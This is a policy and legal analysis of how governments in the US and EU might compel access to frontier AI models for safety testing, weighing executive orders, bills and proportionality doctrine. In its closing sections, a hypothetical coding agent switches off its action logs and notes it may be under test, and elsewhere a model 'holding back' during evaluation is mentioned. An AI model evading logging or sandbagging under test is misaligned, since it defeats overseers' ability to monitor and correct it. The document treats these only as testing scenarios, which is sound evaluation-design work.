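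By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased leading models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. That last provision leaves open whether the government would run a copy of the weights on a secret network or the developer would run the model itself in a facility cleared for secret work.

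Like the British institute, CAISI depends on consent, so its officials have to negotiate for any kind of access that an agreement doesn't cover. The Congressional Research Service criticised the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI because they provided no public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers. The May agreements covered some of those developers, but the companies NIST named did not include Meta, which later signed the Accord.

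### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

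The order doesn't define "access", so a developer could offer only an API account, and officials could propose anything up to a copy of the weights. The order allows at most 30 days of access and sets no minimum. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside testers. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) cites press reports that the administration first planned 90 days and shortened the period to calm industry.

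Just Security points out that the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Press coverage often described the period as a review before public release. The order doesn't define those partners, limit how long they may have the model to themselves, or specify whether the government's access continues after the 30 days.

The NSA judges models by their cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

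The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, protection against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. However, it creates no enforceable rights against the United States, so a developer can't rely on it in court if an agency leaks its secrets, and needs these protections in the agreement itself.

On 5 June the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Without an explicit restriction on use, agencies could use a model in their operations after a developer handed it over for testing.

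The Congressional Research Service says the order could fall short if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too brief to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

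The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a good deal to the UK because its institute relies on early access to American models.

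### Whether "voluntary" describes the practice

The case that it does not rests on what happened in the five weeks after the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, gives the following sequence:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
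- On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It explained that the government had requested this and knew who the partners were.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Conner argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. In his view, the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, which amounts to licensing without an act of Congress or published rules. He worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish enemies, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticizes this administration, but Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may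 have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

Just Security's explanation, written soon after the order, relies less on threats. On this account, the leading developers cooperate because a secretive scheme can benefit them by letting them help write the rules, become "trusted partners" and leave smaller rivals outside. Both explanations may be true, and a company that fears the government has more reason to want to be its partner.

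The administration presents its approach as the opposite of licensing. The order commits the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. When the companies signed the Accord in September, the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

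The export controls don't contradict the wording of the order, though Conner calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. Section 3(c) only prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could use an existing power over exports without breaching either provision. This doesn't answer the complaint that companies now cooperate under pressure.

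The complaint is convincing for decisions about release. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The change came two weeks after a competitor's models disappeared from the market. It is hard to treat a government's request as an ordinary one when that government has just shown what it can do to a company that refuses or is unlucky.

The evidence about access for testing is weaker. CAISI had completed its 40-odd evaluations before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, so fear of those controls cannot explain why developers took part. That fear may explain why they accept new terms, including whatever the August framework contains, but outsiders cannot judge this while the terms are secret. A developer refusing access, releasing its model anyway and suffering no consequences would be a better test.

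Pressure is also a poor substitute for a legal power. A company may grant some access under pressure, but that doesn't establish which kind of access the government is entitled to, who pays for it or what happens to the model afterwards.

### The FRONTIER Act: access for licensed verifiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would compel the biggest developers to open their systems to private inspectors, called independent verification organisations, whom the Commerce Department would license. It would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, both had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore be exempt, however capable its model.

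The verifier would assess whether the developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate against catastrophic risks, and would report at least every six months. The assessment would also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, where the European Commission's legal claim is weak.

Under section 5(e), the developer must give the verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and all other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. The section doesn't mention weights, but "systems" seems broad enough to include the model, so any dispute would be about how much access the assessment requires. For instance, if the developer claims that its model would be safe even if stolen, the verifier has a good case for fine-tuning access, since a thief could retrain the model. The verifier would have a much weaker case for taking away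 a copy of the weights.

Developers could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, provided these were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill gives developers more control over the separate annual audit of whether a company follows its own framework. There, it expressly allows them to require on-premises review and to restrict note-taking and copying, and it lists cybersecurity and national security among the permitted reasons. A developer that wanted the verifier to work on its premises would have to justify this under the first, narrower provision, but it probably could because weights are valuable trade secrets.

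If a developer limits access in a way that matters, the verifier must describe the limit in its report. This discloses a refusal without requiring anyone to decide first whether it was justified. An official who reads that the verifier never saw unedited reasoning text can discount a reassuring finding or order another assessment.

The government itself would mostly get reports. It could demand the unredacted version and "supporting materials" from the developer or the verifier, and could order extra assessments to reproduce a finding or follow up an incident. "Supporting materials" could cover more than the drafters intended. If a verifier kept recordings of a model's internal activity, or the weights, on its own systems, the government could argue that it was entitled to them too, which would give developers another reason to keep the verifier's work on their own machines.

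A developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court. No federal official could use any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to use this procedure against Anthropic or show that its export controls rested on a different ground.

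The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first available one. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. It would not affect state purchasing rules, so a state could still make access for testing a condition of buying a model.

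### S. 2938: code, data and weights on request

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much blunter bill in September 2025. Under S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would run a testing programme in which developers of advanced systems must take part. On request, they would have to provide the material "necessary to carry out the program", which could include:

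- the underlying code
- the training data
- the weights
- the interface or other software that runs the system
- detailed information about its training and design

Under the EU's rules, a developer could argue that "access" to weights means access on its own machines. That argument is harder to make under S. 2938, because the developer must "provide to the Secretary" the materials, which implies delivering them. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could request material long before release.

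Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The ban depends on whether the developer has cooperated, so a company that handed over everything could lawfully release a model even if it had done very badly in the tests.

The main limit on what the department could request is the word "necessary", which would exclude little because the programme's purposes are so wide. They include estimating whether AI could escape human control and developing options for oversight, among them "potential nationalization". The bill contains no rules on how the department must store the weights, who may use them, or when it must delete them. It also doesn't require officials to try a more limited form of access first, and it sets up no procedure for objecting to a request.

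### The Senate draft of September 2026

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters and notes that no text had appeared.

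The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Her position fits better with a power to block releases, because a government that must defend its decision in court will want evidence it gathered itself or can at least check.

### Why a compute trigger may miss frontier models

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is appealing because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and nobody has to test the model to learn whether the law covers it.

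But the 10^26-operation trigger may miss many of the models the bills are meant to reach. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. A commenter replies that Mythos and Fable may still have used more than 10^26. If so, the trigger would cover Anthropic's most capable models but miss several others that were among the best in the world when they came out.

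S. 2938 would not apply to a model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would treat Anthropic as a frontier developer if any of its models had crossed the threshold, but it defines the catastrophic risks that the verifier assesses by reference to "frontier models", so the assessment would not cover the company's smaller models.

The gap will widen as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 in two years and will no longer be above the trigger. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to set the threshold so that it covers dangerous models, taking account of gains in efficiency. They would need to lower the threshold to do that, but the Act only lets them raise it. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint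 resolution approving it.

Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by basing its threshold on what a model can do. But officials may need access to a model to tell whether they should have it, and because the threshold is classified, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

Another possible legal trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it to pace their own progress. Kaplan supports shared measures but cautions that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. A legal trigger based on it would therefore miss abilities developers add at that stage.

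A law would probably work better if it covered every general-purpose model from developers that spend above a certain amount, let officials exempt the harmless ones, and added any other model that scores high enough on published tests of dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act already has spending thresholds, but uses them only to choose among developers that have crossed the compute threshold.

### The instruments compared

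| Instrument | Who gets access | Depth | Compulsory? | Main limits | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Federal government | Developers' test results | Yes | No right under the reporting duty to repeat tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Public, state officials or auditors, depending on the law | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits | Yes | No general right to test models | Enacted; the FRONTIER Act would override them |
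| White House Accord | Auditors the company hires | Not specified | No | Reports go to the board | Signed September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other federal evaluators | Model testing, often with reduced safeguards | No | Terms of each agreement | In use; extended May 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | "Access", undefined | No, by its terms | Up to 30 days; cyber abilities decide coverage | In force |
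| August framework | Federal government | Unpublished | Officially no | Unpublished | Reportedly complete; still secret in October |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers; government gets reports and supporting materials | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" | Yes | Narrowly tailored security rules; 10^26 trigger | Introduced July 2026 |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights | Yes | "Necessary" for the programme; 10^26 trigger | Introduced September 2025 |
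| Senate draft | In dispute | Not published | Yes, as reported | Court challenge to a blocked release | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

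## Applying necessity and proportionality tests to a demand

An official may have a legal power to demand access and still lose in court by demanding too much. In the EU, the general principle of proportionality limits how far any public measure may go. The United States instead has several narrower rules, and the one that applies depends on the right the developer invokes.

### The EU test in three steps

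Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars EU action that goes beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to limits on rights such as privacy, property and the freedom to run a business. Any limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and must genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights.

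The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave a fuller version in 1990 in *Fedesa*, a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. CVCE's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990) summarises the test, which has three steps:

1. The measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim.
2. It must be necessary, so an authority that can choose between several suitable measures must take the least onerous.
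3. It must not be excessive, meaning that its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

The second step compares only measures that achieve the aim. Feshti and Golemi describe it as a choice between instruments that are "equally suitable" but restrict people's interests to different degrees. If a milder measure works less well, the authority may still choose the harsher one, but it must then justify the extra burden at the third step.

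In *Fedesa*, the challengers argued that labels and consumer information would calm the public's fears about hormones without a ban. The Court upheld the ban. It gave the legislature wide discretion over farm policy and would have struck the measure down only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality* (Max-EuP 2012) reports a long-standing criticism that the Court gives EU bodies too much discretion and neglects the third step, which German courts take more seriously. But *Fedesa* concerned a general law, so cases about investigations are a better guide to how a court would treat a demand addressed to one company.

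### Meta v Commission

The closest precedent concerns documents. Alessi (2026), in *T-451/20*, traces it to leaked Facebook papers that the UK Parliament published and to complaints about Facebook Marketplace. The European Commission suspected Facebook of using data and running its platform in ways that harmed competition.

In March 2019 the Commission asked for internal documents by category, and the company sent only a handful. In November it switched to search terms, demanding every document that contained listed words and that certain staff had written or received in a given period. After months of talks, it issued narrower decisions in May 2020, which covered 3 members of staff instead of 58. Under the decision on data practices, the company faced a penalty of €8 million a day if it failed to comply.

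Meta sued in July and handed over almost a million documents in August, while its request to suspend the demands was pending. In October the president of the General Court, which hears such cases first, suspended the decision on data practices until the Commission set up a special procedure for documents that had nothing to do with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), a press release, describes the resulting "virtual data room". Meta would send these documents to the Commission on a separate electronic medium. A few members of the investigation team would examine them in the presence of Meta's lawyers and choose which to put on the file. Meta could remove names and identifying details, but the Commission could ask for the full version if the investigation required it. The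 arrangement also included a procedure for settling disagreements.

In May 2023 the General Court dismissed both of Meta's cases. Meta had argued that the search terms would inevitably catch many irrelevant documents. The court replied that a request is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose" at the time that the information may help it to establish whether a company broke the rules. The court refused to judge the demand as a whole. It reviewed only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed the rest to be valid. Alessi adds that if the court had found some terms too vague, it would have removed only those terms. The Commission also did not have to give a separate reason for each term.

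On privacy, the court applied the conditions in Article 52(1). The Commission had a legal basis for its demand and was protecting competition, and Meta did not claim that the essence of the right was at stake. The court found that, with the data room in place, the demand went no further than necessary and its disadvantages were not excessive.

In the Marketplace case, the General Court held that nobody can tell which documents are irrelevant until someone has run the search. Meta's main complaint on appeal, according to the official notice (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 3 August 2023 by Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd*, 2024), was that this makes the necessity rule almost impossible to enforce, because a company must comply before it can show that the demand was too broad.

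Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court of Justice), recommended in February 2026 that the judges reject both appeals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), he considered that the Commission has some discretion to choose its investigation techniques and that courts cannot assess necessity by quantity alone. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had yet to rule when Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Issued General Court ruling on the legality of Commission request*, ended. Anyone relying on the 2023 judgments would need to check for a later ruling.

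The dispute over the documents outlasted the Marketplace investigation. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reports that the EU fined Meta €797.7 million in that case before the appeal hearing.

### How far the ruling applies to AI models

The standard in *Meta* is easy for a regulator to meet. A model's weights could plainly help show what the model can do, so the Commission could "reasonably suppose" that access to them would be useful. A developer will do better to argue that more limited access would give the Commission the same information, or that the risks of handing over the weights are excessive.

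The company should also make that argument about each kind of access separately. If it attacks a demand only in general terms, the court may presume most of the demand to be lawful, as happened to Meta. Addressing each item separately is easier with a model than with thousands of search terms, because a demand to test a model is likely to list only a few kinds of access. The European Commission's implementing regulation also helps, because it requires the Commission to specify the access it wants, partly to ensure proportionality.

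Meta's only success in court was the interim order that led to the data room, which it won within months. The final judgment took almost three years, and a developer would have replaced the disputed model several times by then. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into seeking interim measures, and they are more likely to win conditions on access than to block it.

The data room is an imperfect precedent for model weights. Meta still had to send the documents to the Commission, so the procedure limited who could read them but did not keep them in the company's custody. The court also relied on officials' duty of professional secrecy. That duty may be enough to protect an executive's private emails, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights from a government server. A court could therefore follow *Meta* on necessity and still reach a different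 result on weights at the third step.

### The separate rules in US law

A US agency needs legal authority to demand access. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI regulation might fare in court, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could run an approval scheme for AI models. If Congress creates a power to demand access, the statute's wording will set the first limit, as with "reasonably necessary" in the FRONTIER Act. The developer can then invoke other rules, mostly constitutional ones.

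| Rule | When it applies | Must the government use the mildest means? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel speech or restrict it because of its content | Yes, if the milder means would be as effective |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws that affect speech but aim at something else | No, but they must not burden much more speech than necessary |
| Exacting scrutiny | Demands to reveal private associations, such as a charity's donors | No, but the demand must be narrowly tailored |
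| Fourth Amendment | Searches and subpoenas | No, they need only be reasonable |
| Takings Clause | The government takes property, which can include trade secrets | No, but the government must pay |
| Civil discovery | Two sides in a lawsuit exchange evidence | Partly, since judges must limit a request if a less burdensome source exists |

Strict scrutiny comes closest to the second step of the EU test, but it is harder for the government to satisfy. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about a law to keep online pornography from children, the Supreme Court required the government to show that milder alternatives, such as filtering software, would be less effective. In *Meta*, by contrast, the company had to show that the Commission's search terms were unnecessary.

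The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* may be more useful to a developer, although it concerned freedom of association. California required charities to give the state a confidential list of their major donors. The Court struck the rule down because the state collected the lists from every charity in advance, rarely used them, and had not seriously considered requesting them only when it needed them. A law requiring every developer to deposit its weights with the government in case they became useful would look similar, if a court accepted that weights deserve comparable protection.

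A government that uses or discloses a company's trade secrets may owe it compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to how the Environmental Protection Agency could use and disclose safety data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and that the government could owe compensation if it broke a statutory promise to keep the data confidential. It owed nothing for data Monsanto submitted after a new law had spelled out how the agency could use it, because the company knew the terms when it chose to apply for a licence.

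A government can't rely on this every time it attaches terms to a licence. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The state argued that disclosure was a condition of selling cigarettes there, but the court still found a taking.

In both cases, the companies worried mainly about what would happen to their secrets after the government had them. A developer would therefore have a weak claim if an agency tested a copy of the weights in secret and then deleted it, but a much stronger one if the agency published the weights, gave them to a competitor or used the model in its own operations. The risk of having to pay for one of the industry's most valuable assets should encourage an agency to commit in writing to limits on how it uses the weights.

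The discovery rules look most like a European proportionality test. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, their resources, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The rule governs lawsuits, not a regulator's demand for testing. Still, US judges have long applied it to secret software, and they often let the other side's experts read source code only on an isolated computer that the code's owner controls.

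### Whether weights are protected speech

If weights are speech under the First Amendment, a developer can try to invoke strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an academic argued that needing a government licence to publish his encryption program abroad restricted his speech. The courts sided with him, but the appeals court stressed that its ruling was narrow and concerned source code, which programmers write and read. Mark and Scher understand the ruling to exclude object code, the version that a machine runs, because it instructs a computer and expresses nothing to people. Weights are even further from human language, since nobody wrote them or can read them as text.

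*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, as Mark and Scher acknowledge, and other decisions support the opposing argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that computer programs can be speech, and remarked that the First Amendment would still protect a novel written entirely in ones and zeros. A developer could also argue that it chooses what a model learns and how it answers, much as an editor shapes a publication. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expressive.

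The comparison with a novel is weak, because people decode a novel to read it, while almost everyone who obtains weights wants to run them. In *Corley*, the court upheld a restriction on publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A demand for weights to test for dangerous abilities is likewise aimed at what a model does, so a developer that persuades a court that weights are speech may still not get the rule it wants.

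This question probably matters more for a ban on publishing weights, which is closer to Mark and Scher's subject, than for a demand to inspect them. Investigators regularly subpoena letters and drafts, which are certainly speech, and courts usually ask only whether the subpoena is reasonable. Officials take a greater legal risk when they make a company write something new about a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A demand for a developer's written views on how its model should handle extremism could be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a demand for the weights.

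### Testing one demand for weights

Suppose the Commission demands a copy of the weights of a closed model on sale in the EU. The Commission wants to know whether a customer who got past the model's refusals could use it to break into a well-defended company network. The developer instead offers API access, without rate limits, to a fixed version of the model with its safeguards off.

The demand easily passes the first step, since testers with a copy of the weights could run the necessary attacks. At the second step, API access may work just as well for showing that the model is dangerous, as it did with OpenAI's Astra models, but not for ruling out the danger.

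The Commission must also compare having a copy of the weights with fine-tuning and white-box testing on the developer's machines, which would allow much the same work. The demand for a copy should therefore fail at the second step unless the Commission can identify something it could not do on those machines, such as use secret test questions.

If it can, a court would move to the third step and compare what the Commission would gain with what could go wrong. It would need to consider how serious the suspected danger is, how much more the testers would learn from a copy of the weights, and how well the government could protect that copy.

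Under the necessity test, a court considers whether less intrusive access would serve the regulator's purpose equally well. A tester with the weights can do everything that a tester with an API can do, and more. If the court compared how much each could learn in total, it would always favor deeper access, and the test would place no limit on depth. The court therefore has to compare how well each kind of access would answer the particular question before the regulator. The more vaguely the regulator states its purpose, the harder it is for the developer to show that shallower access would be enough.

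A necessity test may require the milder method to be as reliable as the more intrusive one, or only good enough. Suppose API testing would detect a dangerous ability in 80 out of 100 models that had it, and testing with the weights would detect it in 95. Under *Fedesa*, as under *Ashcroft*, the API is not equally effective, so the second step doesn't rule out a demand for the weights. The Commission would then have to show that 15 more detections per 100 dangerous models justify the added risk. If the milder method only had to be good enough, the official would have to use the API whenever missing 20 out of 100 dangerous models was tolerable. That might be tolerable for a small update to an existing model, but hardly for a model whose weights the developer is about to publish.

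The first standard is better for severe risks, provided courts take the third step seriously. Otherwise, a regulator could justify any demand by pointing to a tiny gain in reliability.

Nobody has detection rates like these for real models, so the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof and how far judges defer to the regulator. The regulator makes the first decision. *Meta* suggests that EU judges will then allow it some freedom in choosing its methods, although they check whether the evidence behind a technical judgment is accurate and supports the conclusion. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling in 2024, US judges have decided for themselves what a word like "necessary" means in a statute, but they still tend to defer more to an agency on technical facts.

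Courts have more reason to defer to an agency on how much access a test needs than on who should hold the weights. An agency that specializes in testing may well know better than a judge whether API queries could miss something hidden in a model. But when it says the weights would be safe on its own servers, it is assessing itself, and a court should want independent evidence.

### The case for and against a strict ladder

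A least-intrusive-means test is easy to confuse with an exhaustion condition. Under a least-intrusive-means test, a demand fails if a milder one would serve its purpose equally well. Under an exhaustion condition, officials may demand deeper access only after they have tried shallower methods or shown them to be insufficient. In the strictest form of this condition, testers must complete each level of access before moving to the next.

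A ladder of access that starts with API queries would save work for the developer and for an AI Office with few testers, because many tests would end there. It would also make officials learn what their current access doesn't show them before they ask for more. Most importantly, it would avoid handing over weights when less access is enough, and a handover is hard to undo. A government can promise to delete its copy, but the developer has little means of proving that no other copy exists.

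The strongest argument against a strict ladder is that it can defeat the purpose of testing before release. Working through all three of Charnock and colleagues' access levels in turn would take over 12 weeks at their recommended minimum times, even if nobody disputed the results. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 would barely cover the first level.

A ladder also gives the developer too much influence over the evidence. The developer prepares the version that testers query, and may supply the tools and advice on how to use them. If the model does badly because it was set up poorly or is holding back, officials get a reassuring result and lose their grounds for seeking deeper access, even though these are the cases where it matters most.

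Early in the *Meta* case, the Commission's mild first request produced almost nothing. The Commission took 14 months to reach the final version, longer than many AI models remain state of the art. But talks with Meta greatly narrowed the search during the last six of those months. Without pressure to narrow its demand, the Commission might have kept the broader one.

Officials can keep most of that discipline without the delay by comparing the methods on paper before testing starts. Under the least-onerous rule in *Fedesa*, the legislature didn't have to try labelling before it banned the hormones. Testers can also use several kinds of access at once, for example by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the developer's machines while they query another. Requiring milder tests first makes sense only before moving the weights to a government's machines, because that step adds the most risk and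 is the hardest to reverse. Even then, an exception is reasonable if the developer has obstructed the milder tests, since it would otherwise benefit from the delay.

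## Showing that API testing is not enough

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems contain the clearest examples of exhaustion conditions. These systems include remote face recognition and some software for police and border guards.

### The AI Act's conditions for high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities check high-risk systems that are already on sale. They can get the developer's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as their work requires. Paragraph 13 of *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online copy of the current text, sets two further conditions for source code. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and testing and checks based on the developer's data and documentation must be "exhausted or proved insufficient". In their legal commentary *Market Surveillance and Control of AI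 Systems in the Union Market*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out that a request must meet both conditions and that the Act gives no examples of when it does.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* has a similar rule for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. A notified body examines the documentation and data, can ask the developer for more evidence or further tests, and runs its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the developer's. It can get access to the trained model and its "relevant parameters", which include the weights, only after all other reasonable means have been "exhausted and have proven to be insufficient".

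Article 74 requires that other methods have been exhausted "or" proved insufficient, while Annex VII says "and". An authority acting under Article 74 can therefore argue that a method is bound to fail without running it to the end. A notified body acting under Annex VII seems to have to show both, although it could reply that a test that is bound to fail is not a "reasonable" means. The Act also has a less strict requirement, in a provision that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for help after making "all appropriate efforts" to get that information.

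These conditions don't limit the Commission's power to test general-purpose models themselves, but the AI Office will still have to work with Article 74(13). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, puts the Office in charge of supervising many of the AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and lets it use Article 74(13) to get source code. It also lets the Office order developers to "provide access to" those systems, with no exhaustion condition. A developer will probably argue that the Office can't use this general power to get source code. There is no practice to learn from yet, because the requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems.

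Under Article 74(13), the authority already has a right to the documents and datasets, so the methods it must exhaust give it fairly generous access. If the article is used as a template for general-purpose models, a developer that wants similar protection for its weights should first offer good API access. A test that fails because of the developer's own rate limits is not evidence of what API testing can do.

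### What to put in the record

Article 74(13) requires a "reasoned request" but doesn't prescribe its form. Suppose a regulator fears that a model working as a coding agent sometimes switches off the logs that record its actions. After testing through an API, the testers could file this record:

| Entry | What the testers write |
| --- | --- |
| The question | Does the model switch off its logs in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks? |
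| The tests run | 3,000 different coding tasks through an API, with unedited reasoning text. The model never switched off its logs. |
| The effort spent | Two engineers for nine days, with the developer's recommended tools. The prompts, settings and token budgets are attached. |
| Why the tests can't answer | In 900 tasks the model wrote that it might be in a test. More tasks of this kind would not show what it does when it has no such suspicion. |
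| Why the next level would help | Testers could delete those remarks from the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether it then switches off its logs. |

According to the record, the testers asked only for the ability to edit the model's reasoning. If they had asked for the weights, they would have had to explain why editing the reasoning was not enough.

The reason for demanding more than API access has to concern the specific model and question being tested, so citing Casper and colleagues for the general claim that black-box access is insufficient isn't enough. It is better to show that the developer's own staff used deeper access to answer the same question. Apollo Research notes that, under the EU's Code of Practice, adequate access for a developer's in-house testers includes the model's internal activity and gradients, as appropriate.

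The testers should also decide how many tasks to run, and what counts as a failure, before they see any results. Otherwise they could stop when the results happen to suit them, and the usual statistical guarantees would no longer hold.

### What a clean result proves

The model passed all 3,000 tasks, but its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent (one result doesn't help predict another), the chance of passing n tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

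If a model completes 3,000 tasks without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, because a model that failed more often would complete all 3,000 less than 5% of the time. But the regulator asked about a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, or 0.01%, so this bound is ten times too high.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $168 a trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | $50,000 |
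| 0.1% | 3,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | $500 million |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into Zero Energy is $168. Short questions cost far less to run, so a shortage of good questions limits those tests more often than cost does.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate the number of incidents. At 0.1%, a model that performs ten million tasks a day would switch off its logs about 10,000 times a day.

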